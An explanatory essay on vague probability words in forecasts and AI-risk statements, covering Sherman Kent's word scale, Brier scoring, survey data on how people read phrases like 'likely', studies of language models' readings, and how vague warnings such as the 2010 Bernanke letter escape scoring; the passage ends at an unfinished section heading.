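# Vague wording in forecasts and in statements about AI risk

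## What "serious possibility" meant in 1951, and what a checkable forecast needs

A verbal probability is a word or phrase that expresses how likely something is, such as "unlikely", "probably" or "a serious possibility". Government advisers, scientists and company executives use such phrases to talk about the future. People who warn of dangers from artificial intelligence, or play them down, use them about events as large as human extinction. A speaker and a listener can attach very different chances to the same phrase without noticing, and once the forecast date has passed, nobody can tell from the phrase how good the forecast was. American intelligence analysts ran into both problems in the early years of the Cold War.

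### The Yugoslav estimate

On 20 March 1951 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) issued National Intelligence Estimate 29-51, "Probability of an Invasion of Yugoslavia in 1951", a joint judgment by the US intelligence services for the president and his senior advisers. Yugoslavia was communist but had broken with Moscow, and Washington wanted to know whether its neighbours would attack. The full conclusion survives in the CIA's *Yugoslavia*, a briefing file from that spring. The analysts could not tell whether the Kremlin expected an easy success, thought the West would make an attack not worth attempting, or would attack whatever the risk of general war. But because of military and propaganda preparations in the Soviet satellite states, they concluded that an attack in 1951 "should be considered a serious possibility". They expected that satellite troops would carry out any attack, with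 "unofficial" Soviet help.

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, had joined the CIA a few months earlier as deputy chief of the office that wrote the estimates. He ran the office from 1952 to 1967, according to Donald Steury's introduction to *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994). *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) describes a conversation a few days after the Yugoslav estimate went out. The chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, probably the estimate's most important reader, asked Kent what odds "serious possibility" meant. Kent said he personally had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was surprised, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

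Kent then put the same question to his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, the senior analysts who had agreed on the wording. The lowest odds they gave were about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20. Kent and his colleague Max Foster, a lawyer, found this more alarming than the misunderstanding with the State Department. About twenty specialists had worked on the draft and the heads of the intelligence services had approved it, yet the people responsible had not agreed on whether an attack was more likely than not. It was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether the Board had reached any real agreement in the previous five months.

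The phrase also made it hard to tell whether the analysts had changed their estimate. The CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951), which followed on 4 May, lists as new evidence a Bulgarian tank division and four infantry divisions at the Yugoslav border, jet aircraft in most of the satellite states, and sharper propaganda. The analysts decided that this evidence gave "added emphasis" to the earlier conclusion, but they repeated the phrase "serious possibility". A reader who had taken it to mean 20 percent could not know whether to move to 25 or to 50. Yugoslavia was not attacked in 1951.

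### Kent's table, and the poets

Kent's 1964 essay, which the CIA at first kept classified, was his attempt at a repair. He and Foster had started with eleven phrases and tried to attach odds to each. They gave that up, because the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support and no reader would have recovered them from the words anyway. On the second attempt they began with the numbers and allowed themselves five grades:

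| Phrase | Chance | Margin, give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6% |
| Probable | 75% | about 12% |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10% |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5% |

The bands leave small gaps, so a 15 percent chance falls between the last two. Kent also used his own scale a little loosely, telling readers that "unlikely", a synonym for "probably not", meant about one chance in four. Still, the table would have exposed the Board's disagreement in 1951. Kent's 65 percent falls under "probable" and his most sceptical colleague's 20 percent under "probably not", so the Board would have had to argue over the odds before agreeing on a sentence.

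"Possible" has no row because Kent reserved it for events that are neither certain nor impossible, and whose odds can't be estimated from the evidence. For these, an analyst should write "possible" and add nothing, to alert the reader that the matter may need contingency planning. Where there is evidence for odds, "possible" wastes the reader's time, since in a field of ten horses it is possible that any of them will win, even the weakest. Kent's first rule was therefore that nobody may modify the word, because "serious possibility", "distinct possibility" and "barely possible" all imply odds without stating them. He applied the same ban to "could", "may" and "might", which he listed as synonyms, and noted that "could" can also report a capability. "The Soviets could develop such a radar" may mean only that they know how.

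The rule depends on analysts being free to say they cannot estimate the odds, and Kent conceded that they often were not. When told that something was impossible to estimate, officials tended to ask what the analysts were paid for, or threatened to take the question to people who knew less.

Kent called his own side "mathematicians" and his opponents inside the CIA, disparagingly, "poets". One poet accused him of using artificial definitions to give language a "bogus precision". The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman later tested a version of this complaint on officers at the Naval War College, and the results cast doubt on it, according to the CIA's review of *War and Chance*. The poets also defended phrases such as "may well". They argued that an analyst who suspects Khrushchev had something in the back of his mind may lack the evidence for "probably" but still want to convey more than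 "may". Kent answered that analysts used such phrases to suggest odds while avoiding responsibility for them. The poets replied by inviting him to write something without fudging.

Their best argument was that there are probably as many poets among the readers as among the writers, and a poet will miss the distinction between "probable" and "almost certain" however carefully the writer draws it. Kent granted the point: "I am not reconciled; I deplore it." The Cuban missile crisis was then a recent example. In September 1962 his Board issued an estimate on whether the Soviet Union would put offensive missiles in Cuba. Smith (1969), in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, recalled a laboured paper that never actually stated that the Soviets would "probably" not do it. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, remembered it as advice "without reservation"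 that they would not. Smith, who wrote estimates himself, thought Kennedy partly right, since the paper as a whole did leave that impression, and concluded that the drafters might as well have followed Kent and written "improbable".

The objection about readers is stronger against a table of words than against numbers. A reader who ignores the table can interpret "probable" in his own way, but he has much less room to reinterpret "75 percent". But Kent never proposed printing the percentages beside each judgment. He wanted the estimators to think in odds and then publish a word from the list.

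The mathematicians also used words inconsistently. Photo-interpreters used "possible" for an identification more likely than any other, which was close to Kent's "probable". In one research project, "firm" meant 90 to 95 percent. Combining hedges added to the confusion. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75 percent, "we believe it is likely" ought to mean about 56 percent, which no writer intends. Kent also saw a problem with the terms in the table. A 30 percent chance of something grave deserves attention, but calling it "improbable" would make it sound dismissible.

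Kent suspected that analysts faced with a hard but possible estimate look for an expression that conveys a definite meaning and yet "absolves us completely of the responsibility", or at least puts some distance between them and the judgment. His main example was "serious possibility". He put "it appears", "suggests" and "reportedly" in the same group because they don't specify to whom the thing appears or how much the report is worth. Kent was writing as an insider about motives that included his own, and he offered no other evidence for this explanation.

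The table had a poor reception. A few copies went up on office walls, and some colleagues wanted it inside the back cover of every estimate, but "a good many did take a little trouble and laughed". Foster left early, and Kent fell back on nagging people one at a time. *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts*, an article from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, attributes the failure to institutional inertia and bad incentives. David Wark's 1964 survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found no consensus among readers on what "serious possibility" meant. The intelligence services took decades to adopt official word scales.

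### What a scorable forecast contains

Kent cared whether readers understood an estimate when it arrived, while Smith wanted to know whether the estimates had been any good. Audiences kept asking Smith how often the office had been right, so he tried to calculate a success rate and found that he could not. Some judgments, such as that a foreign leader was "in serious trouble", could never be confirmed or refuted. Others depended on a condition, such as an American action, that was never met. And if analysts forecast 500 missiles and the Soviets built 510, it was unclear how many more would have made the forecast wrong.

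A forecast avoids these troubles if it names an event, a deadline and a probability clearly enough for a stranger to check it later. Such a forecast is scorable. The event and the deadline make possible a resolution, which is a finding, after the deadline, that the event did or did not happen. The Yugoslav estimate was better by this standard than its reputation suggests, because it named an event, an attack on Yugoslavia, and a deadline, the end of 1951. The event was not precisely defined. Border incidents were already frequent and the analysts expected any Soviet help to be "unofficial", so a stranger would need to know how large an incursion counted as an attack. The more serious problem was that the estimate did not give a clear probability.

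Without it, a resolution has nothing to act on. Smith took "probably" to mean about 60 percent, where Kent had put it at 75, and asked what to do when such an event fails to happen. Perhaps, he suggested, the judgment was 60 percent wrong. A better rule had been in print since 1950. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over $N$ forecasts one takes the average:

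$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$ and $o_i$ is its outcome. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier himself added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his figures run from 0 to 2; the ones below are halved.) Smith's 60 percent forecast of something that failed to happen scores 0.6² = 0.36. For the Yugoslav case the arithmetic looks like this:

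| Who | Chance of attack | Score if no attack | Score if attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest Board member | 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Kent | 65% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Highest Board member | 80% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Squaring the error may look arbitrary, but it has a purpose. Brier complained that earlier scoring systems tempted forecasters to play the system and announce something other than what they believed. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is $p$ and announces $q$. The score he should expect is

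$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right does not depend on what he announces, and the second is zero only if he announces what he believes. If Kent believed the probability was 65 percent, he could expect a score of about 0.23 by saying so, 0.25 by saying 50 percent, and 0.35 by saying 100 percent. So a forecaster who cares about his score has a reason to announce neither more nor less confidence than he has.

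A long run of forecasts can also be tested for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events he gives a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way. When the forecaster had given rain a chance of 80 percent or more, it rained only half the time, so he needed to adjust his scale. Calibration alone is not enough. In another set of ten forecasts that Brier worked through, it rained three times. A forecaster who said 30 percent every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21, but would not have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The actual forecasts, which distinguished the wet occasions from the dry ones, did better, at about 0.10.

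The Board's most sceptical member has the better score, 0.04, but that doesn't show he understood the Kremlin better than Kent did. An event with a 65 percent chance fails to happen about one time in three. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0 or 100 percent, because any probability in between allows for both results. The Wharton article gives the example of a law forecast to have a 25 percent chance of being upheld. When the law survives, people call the forecast wrong, though a 25 percent chance means this should happen one time in four. Smith found that senior officials treated "probably" the same way, denouncing the estimate as entirely wrong if the event did not occur.

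A series of forecasts is easier to test than a single one, because bad luck becomes a less plausible excuse as the misses add up. Suppose Kent had given 65 percent to twenty unrelated events and only five had happened. If 65 percent had been the right probability each time, five or fewer would happen about once in 3,200 such series, so it would be reasonable to stop trusting his figures. The questions also have to be hard enough to matter. Smith guessed that the vast majority of the judgments in the estimates were correct, but he saw little to be proud of because most had been too easy.

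Small probabilities also take much longer to test. Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten unrelated disasters a 1 percent chance, another gives each a 5 percent chance, and none of them happens. That outcome had a 90 percent chance if the first forecaster was right and a 60 percent chance if the second was, and the difference is hardly enough to choose between the two forecasters.

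## How people interpret words such as "likely", "unlikely" and "possible"

A forecaster who writes "unlikely" instead of "20 percent" can still be tested over many forecasts if everyone agrees what number the word stands for. Since the 1960s, psychologists, statisticians and intelligence officers have measured how much people agree, mostly by asking them to assign a percentage to each phrase in a list. People agree fairly well on some words and poorly on others, and the number they give also depends on the event the word describes.

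### The numbers people give

Wark sent his 1964 questionnaire to intelligence offices and to policy staffs in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, and 240 analysts and 63 policy officers replied. The analysts assigned a probability to each of 41 expressions, in steps of ten percentage points. Wark counted a consensus on an expression if at least 70 percent of the answers lay within 10 points of the most common answer and fewer than 20 percent of respondents called the expression impossible to quantify. Sixteen expressions met this standard, including "almost certainly", "probably", "likely" and "unlikely". "Could", "might", "possibly" and "we believe" did not. For "serious possibility", the phrase that had earlier caused Kent trouble, only about half the answers lay within 10 points of the most common one, and the significant range ran from 25 to 95 percent.

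The largest recent survey began as an online quiz by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski. He reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that over 5,000 people gave percentages for 19 phrases. In *Tidy Tuesday*, Thimons (2026) computed the medians and spread from the 5,174 sets of answers in the public dataset. The last column below leaves out the lowest and highest tenth of the answers.

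| Phrase | Wark's analysts, commonest answer | Kucharski's quiz, median | Middle 80% of quiz answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 90 | 95 | 90–99 |
| Likely | 70 | 75 | 60–85 |
| Probable | 75 | 75 | 60–85 |
| Realistic possibility | not asked | 60 | 25–80 |
| Better than even | 60 | 60 | 51–65 |
| Could happen | 50 | 40 | 15–60 |
| Might happen | 50 | 40 | 15–60 |
| Unlikely | 20 | 20 | 5–30 |
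| Slight chance | 10 | 10 | 5–25 |
| Highly unlikely | not asked | 5 | 1–20 |

Some phrases are worded slightly differently in the two lists, such as "could" in one and "could happen" in the other. Wherever both surveys asked about a phrase, the typical answers are within 10 points of each other, although Cold War analysts filled in one survey and internet users the other. The typical reading of these phrases has therefore changed little in sixty years. People disagree most about phrases built on possibility, as the last column shows. "Realistic possibility" had the widest spread of all 19 phrases. British intelligence assessments use it for a chance of 40 to 50 percent, but the typical quiz-taker reads it as more likely than not. For "about even", by contrast, at least 80 percent of people wrote exactly 50.

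Neither sample represents the public. Wark suspected that many people who disliked putting numbers on words had not returned the form. Kucharski's participants chose to take a quiz about probability, and most were well-educated native English speakers from Britain or the United States. Within that group, age, country and education made little difference. Americans' estimates, for instance, were about 1.03 times as high as Britons'. When YouGov, a polling company, asked Britons to rate 16 such words from 0 to 10, "likely" averaged 6.65, a little below the quiz-takers' figure.

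The table also makes "could" and "possibly" look better understood in 1964 than they were. If an analyst marked several neighbouring answers, Wark recorded their average, so the answer of someone who thought "possible" covered everything from 10 to 90 was recorded as 50. Some of the analysts counted in the peak at 50 may have thought the word could mean any probability.

Average readings of these words have caused confusion because they can hide wide disagreement between individuals. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected the average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies, whose participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions the averages varied only modestly between studies, and Mosteller and Youtz thought the words might be suitable for an official code. They made an exception for "possible",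 which had distinctly different meanings for different people. But two groups can both average 70% for "likely" while each contains people who mean 55% and people who mean 90%, so an individual reader's figure may be far from the average.

In *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?*, Andrew and Michael Mauboussin (2018) asked 1,700 people what probabilities they attach to such words. For "likely", 90 percent of the answers lay between 55 and 90 percent. For "real possibility", 90 percent lay between 20 and 80 percent, a range about as wide as the one Kent found in his own office. Even for "always", some answers were as low as 90 percent.

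Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, found that even the averages are less steady than the 1990 collection suggests. They pooled 21 studies published between 1967 and 2018, covering 35 expressions that each appeared in at least four of the studies. For 29 of the 35, the averages differed between studies by more than chance would explain. The studies were small, with a median of 70 participants. Most used students, and only one asked patients. "Impossible" averaged 7 percent. Anyone who departs from its literal meaning, 0 percent, can only give a higher number, and averages near both ends of the scale get pulled toward the middle in this way.

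People largely agree on how to rank these phrases from least to most likely. Vogel and colleagues cite a comparison in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 phrases in much the same order but gave them considerably different numbers. They also cite evidence that each person uses the words fairly consistently. A reader who follows one forecaster for years could therefore learn what that forecaster means by "likely", but someone who reads the word once in a newspaper could not.

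### Small chances, vague quantities and "non-trivial"

The middle 80 percent of the quiz answers run from 60 to 85 percent for "likely" and from 1 to 20 percent for "highly unlikely". People seem to agree more about "highly unlikely" in percentage points, since its range covers 19 points and the range for "likely" covers 25, but for a rare disaster the ratio between the two ends is what matters. If an accident would kill a million people, the expected toll is 600,000 to 850,000 when the accident is "likely" and 10,000 to 200,000 when it is "highly unlikely". Two officials could both accept that the accident is "highly unlikely" and still disagree twentyfold about how much to spend on preventing it.

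Expressions of time and quantity can be just as vague. Wark included nine of them, and for seven, more than a quarter of the respondents said that no figure would fit. A third said this of "significant", as in "a significant portion", and the rest most often chose 20 to 50 percent. Almost everyone gave a length for "the next few years", but 19 percent marked two to three years, 30 percent two to four and 34 percent two to five. Readers of a warning that something "could" happen "in the next few years" therefore have to guess both how likely it is and how soon it might happen.

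People who write about AI danger often use "non-trivial", "non-negligible" and "serious risk". None of these is among Wark's 41 expressions, the 35 that Vogel and colleagues pooled, or Kucharski's 19. The closest phrases with measurements are "serious possibility" and "realistic possibility", and people's interpretations of both vary very widely. There is reason to expect interpretations of the unmeasured phrases to vary at least as widely. "Non-trivial" means that a chance is above some threshold, but the reader has to supply the threshold, and the one for worrying about extinction may be a thousandth of the one for worrying about rain. "Serious risk" is also ambiguous, because "serious" can describe how likely the harm is or how bad it would be.

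### What moves a reading

The surveys mostly presented words without context. Wark also tested some of his words in sentences from real intelligence documents and got nearly the same numbers, but he used only one sentence each time and called the result inconclusive. Controlled experiments have since found several ways context affects how people interpret these words.

How people interpret a probability phrase depends partly on the base rate, meaning how common the event is in general. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence. In experiments that Thomas Wallsten and colleagues published in 1986, people took the same phrase to mean a higher chance when it described a frequent event than when it described a rare one. By the same pattern, "a good chance of snow" would suggest a higher probability in January than in April. People appear to combine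 what the speaker tells them with what they already expected.

People also read these words as meaning a higher chance when the event described is more severe, as several later experiments found by varying severity while holding the base rate equal. In one, participants took "possible" to mean a higher chance when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, though the two conditions were equally prevalent. A plausible explanation is that listeners know speakers hedge more, out of tact, when the news is bad. When a doctor says that deafness is "possible", they therefore assume the chance is higher than the word suggests.

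None of these experiments asked about human extinction, so applying their results to it is an inference. The severity effect suggests that readers would assign "possible" a higher probability when it describes extinction than when it describes a chatbot giving wrong answers, at least if they think an expert is breaking bad news gently. The base rate would lower their estimates, because humanity has never gone extinct and readers who regard the idea as science fiction start near zero. Which effect is stronger probably depends on readers' prior opinions and on whether they suspect the speaker of softening or dramatising the message. If so, a vague warning about extinction will tend to make worried readers more worried and leave unworried readers where they were, while both groups think they have understood it.

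An official word scale may make this worse. Mandel and Irwin (2021) cite work showing that context also influences which word a speaker picks. If speakers and listeners adjust for severity by the same amount, the two adjustments may cancel. Under a scale that gives "unlikely" the same range for every event, speakers are not allowed to adjust their wording for severity, but listeners can still adjust their interpretation.

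A third influence is a phrase's directionality, which is whether it points attention to an event happening ("some chance") or not happening ("doubtful"), apart from the probability it conveys. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun described a medical treatment to people using two phrases that both suggested roughly a one-in-three chance that it would help. Most people recommended the treatment when they read that there was "some possibility" it would work, and most advised against it when they read that this was "quite uncertain". So a phrase can imply a recommendation that the number alone does not. Negative phrases also tend to suggest that the probability has fallen, so a listener who hears "it is doubtful" may infer that the speaker used to think the event more likely.

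Phrases that look like opposites aren't symmetric around 50 percent either. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found that positive expressions are closer to 50 percent than their negative counterparts, except for phrases built on the word "chance". In Kucharski's data, the median reading of "probable" was 75 percent, which leaves a 25 percent chance that the event won't happen, while the median for "improbable" was 10 percent. An engineer who says that a safeguard will "probably" hold and one who says that its failure is "improbable" might have the same figure in mind, but by these medians the audience would put the chance of failure at 25 percent in the first case and 10 percent in the second.

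Teigen and other collaborators reversed the usual question by giving people the distribution first. Participants might see a chart of how long a batch of laptop batteries had lasted and then complete the sentence "It is unlikely that a battery will last ... hours". An official scale would have allowed any duration that one battery in five or ten had reached, but many people chose a duration longer than any on the chart. This is called the extremity effect. In surveys people write "20 percent" beside "unlikely", but when they use the word about quantities they seem to reserve it for things that don't happen. Similarly, people complete sentences containing "can" with the highest value in the range.

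People who follow a published scale can still be misunderstood. For example, a geologist who believes there is a 15 percent chance that a lava flow will reach a village can correctly call this "unlikely", but the villagers may take the word to mean that it has never happened before.

### Putting the number beside the word

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, tried to solve the problem by including a translation table in its reports. In the table, "very likely" means a chance above 90 percent, "likely" above 66 percent, "unlikely" below 33 percent and "very unlikely" below 10 percent. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers interpret the words this way. Mandel and Irwin (2021) summarise the experiments in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*. In the first,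 from 2009, participants read sentences from IPCC reports and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each sentence was meant to convey. One group got no guidance, and another could open the translation table at any time. A third group saw the range printed inside the sentence, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]".

The third group's estimates came closest to the IPCC's meanings and were less bunched toward the middle of the scale, and its ranges were narrower. Free access to the table helped much less, which suggests that a definition in an appendix is a poor substitute for a number in the sentence. Budescu's group later repeated the comparison with samples from 24 countries in 17 languages and again found the in-sentence format better. Another team got the same result with the scale that American intelligence agencies use.

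These experiments left open whether the word adds anything when a number is given. Mandel and Irwin tested this on 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States, using the scale in NATO's intelligence doctrine, where "likely" means 60 to 90 percent and "unlikely" means 10 to 40 percent. Participants read an analyst's forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or, in other versions, would die. They then estimated the probability the analyst had in mind. The forecast gave the word, the word with its range, or only the range. Agreement was higher on all three measures when the forecast included the range, and participants were less prone to answer 50 percent. Adding the word to the range did not improve the results.

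A medical experiment that Mandel and Irwin cite suggests that adding a word to a number can do harm. Patients reading about a cancer treatment overestimated its risks when told that a side effect affected "up to 1 in 10" people, and overestimated them far more when the same figure came with the word "common". All of this research concerns whether readers end up with the writer's number, not whether they then make better decisions or whether the number was accurate.

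### "A fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

Despite these results, most organisations that issue such judgments have adopted word scales rather than numbers. Mandel and Irwin report that 99.9 percent of the probabilistic forecasts in a sample of tweets from the US National Weather Service used words. Several experiments have found that speakers on average prefer to give probabilities in words, while listeners prefer to receive numbers. In one early study, the speakers were physicians and the listeners were their patients. Psychologists call this difference in preference a paradox because the same people are sometimes speakers and sometimes listeners.

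The usual explanations for why speakers prefer words to numbers are that words are easier to produce and that speakers doubt their audience can handle numbers. Ruth Beyth-Marom suggested in 1982 that speakers may also like words because nobody can check them, and Kent suspected something similar of his analysts. But Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which speakers in medicine and intelligence tended to prefer numbers, and more so as the consequences became more serious.

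In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, to evaluate a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) retells what happened next from a 1979 history by Peter Wyden. The Joint Chiefs thought success unlikely and agreed among themselves on odds of about 30 percent, but they told the president that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later said that he and his colleagues expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy took it to mean favourable odds. The invasion failed within days, and Kennedy resented that his advisers had not expressed their doubt more clearly. According to Wyden, Gray was still severely troubled in 1977 that he hadn't insisted on figures.

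The case is stronger evidence of the misunderstanding than of its consequences. Much of the account relies on Gray's memory sixteen years later, and a president who wanted Castro gone might have approved the plan even at 30 percent. But unlike in the Yugoslav estimate, where the authors had never settled on a number, the authors here had one and left it out, which misled the president, who had to decide whether to approve the plan.

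### Language models as readers of probability words

Many people now read risk reports in summaries written by language models, which may keep the original hedge, replace it with another, or turn it into a percentage. Two papers from 2026 compare the numbers that language models attach to probability words with the numbers that people attach to them.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models from six developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven expressions, presented without context. They compared the answers with the human averages that Mosteller and Youtz had collected. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave nearly the same figures for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51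 among the models and about 37 among people. The models also differed most from one another on this word.

Most of the other words also had somewhat higher values than in the human data. If a model uses "unlikely" to mean 25 percent and its user takes it to mean 15 percent, the user will underestimate the intended probability, and "side effects are unlikely" will sound safer than it should. The gap seemed about two points larger for negative words than for positive ones, but Petridis and colleagues call that difference only suggestive.

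They also tested each model's consistency by giving it a number, asking for a matching word, and then asking in a separate query what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's answer differed from the original number by 4.5 points on average. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was off by 27.7 points, worse than the 25 expected from answering 50 every time. So a chain of summaries that converts numbers to words and back can lose a little information or nearly all of it, depending on the model.

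The comparison is limited because the human averages date from 1990 or earlier, so some of the gap could reflect change in the language, and because Petridis and colleagues used only one wording of each prompt. They also tested words on their own, while a summary concerns a particular claim. They cite an earlier experiment by Catarina Belem and colleagues, in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it accompanied a statement that the models' other answers treated as true. People show this bias too, but much less. It could affect summaries of contested topics, because the number a model assigned to an author's "possible" would partly depend on whether the model treated the author's claim as true.

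Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answer science questions with a hedge attached. They then fitted a value to each hedge according to how well it predicted correct answers. The value for "very likely" was 36 percent, compared with 85 percent for people, and the value for "likely" was zero, compared with 66 percent. The zero may only mean that the model seldom used "likely", or used it on a few questions that it got wrong. Because GPT-4o was not asked what the words meant, these figures are better evidence that it chose its hedges badly than that it misunderstood them. Choosing hedges badly is the more worrying fault for someone reading a model's own assessment of a risk, since knowing what "very likely" usually means would not help.

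## How a vaguely worded forecast escapes being scored

A Brier score requires a probability, an outcome and a rule about which forecasts count, and vague wording can leave any of these unclear. A word such as "likely" leaves the probability unspecified. An undefined event leaves the outcome unclear, and so does a missing deadline, because an event that has not happened yet may still happen later. An unstated condition, such as "if we do nothing", leaves it unclear whether the forecast counts. Any one of these gaps is enough for a speaker to avoid a bad score, and many public forecasts have all four.

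### Choosing the number afterwards

Kent's colleagues took their own phrase "serious possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 percent. If a commentator uses the phrase about an event today and nobody asks him for a number, he can wait until the outcome is known to explain what he meant.

On a scale where lower is better, a forecast of 20 percent scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not, and the scores are reversed for a forecast of 80 percent. A commentator whose forecast was vague can say afterwards that he meant 80 percent if the event happened and 20 percent if it didn't, so he can always claim 0.04. A colleague who thought the odds were even and said "50 percent" beforehand scores 0.25 either way, about six times worse, though she may have known just as much. The commentator need not be lying, because people tend to remember their earlier opinions as closer to the outcome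 than they were.

In February 2022 Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, called a Russian attack on Ukraine a "distinct possibility". Surveyed readers have taken that phrase to mean a probability anywhere from 21 to 84 percent. Russia invaded, so the lowest reading would give Sullivan a Brier score of 0.62 and the highest 0.03, where 0 is perfect. He was right to raise the alarm on either reading, but we can't tell from the phrase how much he knew.

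A long series of forecasts can expose a bad forecaster whose numbers are fixed. It does much less when the readings stay open. Say the commentator calls 100 unrelated events serious possibilities, and 30 of them happen. His average score depends on who fixes the reading, and when:

| How the reading is settled | Average score |
|---|---|
| 20% for every event, fixed beforehand | 0.22 |
| 80% for every event, fixed beforehand | 0.46 |
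| One reading for all events, chosen afterwards (30%) | 0.21 |
| A separate reading for each event, chosen afterwards | 0.04 |

The last figure would still be 0.04 if 10 or 90 of the events had happened, if he had picked the events at random, or if he had made another thousand forecasts. A calibration check wouldn't reveal this, because all the events he now puts at 80 percent happened and none of those at 20 percent did, which makes him look too cautious. Holding him to a single reading removes most of his advantage. He can still choose 30 percent, which gives him the best score, but then he does no better than someone who gave every event the same chance and couldn't tell which 30 of the 100 would happen.

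### The letter to Ben Bernanke

In November 2010 about two dozen economists, investors and commentators published an open letter urging Ben Bernanke, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, to stop a plan to buy a large quantity of bonds. The plan, a form of quantitative easing, was meant to push interest rates down and help the economy recover. The letter's best-known claim is that the purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation" (Manhattan Institute, *An Open Letter to Ben Bernanke*). The signatories gave no probability, rate of inflation or date. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, and the journalist Dan Gardner discuss the letter in *Superforecasting*.

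The Fed bought the bonds. Four years later, with consumer prices rising slowly, reporters asked the signatories what they now thought. According to Bloomberg's *Fed Critics Say 10 Letter Warning Inflation Still Right* (2014), everyone who commented stood by the letter, and they relied on one gap after another in its wording to defend it.

Some signatories counted a different kind of inflation. James Grant, who publishes a newsletter on interest rates, saw plenty of it, "not at the checkout counter, necessarily, but on Wall Street". Richard Bove, a bank analyst, pointed out that the consumer price index leaves out house prices and bond prices. Share prices had risen enormously. But the signatories had dealt with financial markets in a separate sentence, where they worried that the purchases would distort them, so a reader in 2010 would naturally have taken "inflation" to mean rising prices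 for things like groceries and rent.

Even if "inflation" means a rise in consumer prices, people can disagree about whether the forecast came true. The Fed's preferred measure of inflation reached 2.9 percent within a year of the new purchases and later stayed below 2 percent for 27 months, according to Financial Advisor's *Open Letters*. Suppose a signatory had given a probability of 70 percent. One sensible reading of the letter is that inflation would exceed 2.5 percent at some point in the first year, which it did, so he would score 0.09. Another sensible reading is that it would exceed 4 percent by the end of 2014. It did not, so he would score 0.49.

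The historian Niall Ferguson relied on the missing deadline in 2013, when he wrote, "Note that word 'risk.' And note the absence of a date," and added that the risk still existed. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, was more candid, telling Bloomberg that the clever thing forecasters do is "never give a number and a date". He then forecast that core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, would go above 2 percent: "I don't know when, but they will." He described a clear event without hedging and left out only the date. Inflation did rise far above 2 percent in 2021, after a pandemic that nobody had in mind in 2014, but his wording gives no way to decide whether that counts as a correct forecast.

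The philosopher Karl Popper illustrated this gap with coin tosses in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). A few tosses are usually enough to refute the claim that each head is immediately followed by a tail. But no number of tosses can refute the claim that each head is eventually followed by a tail, because the tail could still come later.

Other signatories added a condition. The economist Geoffrey Wood told Bloomberg that inflation could arrive if the Fed failed to slow money growth as the economy grew. John Taylor, an economist at Stanford, wrote in Economics One's *Response to Email About QE and a Letter* that the inflation risks were "still there" but depended on whether the Fed would unwind its purchases. The warning then fits either outcome, because low inflation can be taken to mean that the Fed unwound in time and high inflation that it did not. Taylor had set out risks of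 this policy before Congress in February 2009, and the letter itself mentions that returning to normal policy would be difficult, but its sentence about inflation doesn't specify what the Fed would have to do for the warning to lapse.

"If we do nothing" is the most common version of such a condition, and people nearly always do something. If the disaster doesn't come, the speaker can credit the response, and if it does, he can say the response was too small. Sometimes he will be right to credit the response, since a good warning may well prevent the disaster. Stating the condition precisely makes the forecast honest, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can score it. Smith, for example, could not score estimates that depended on actions the United States never took.

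### Is a warning a prediction?

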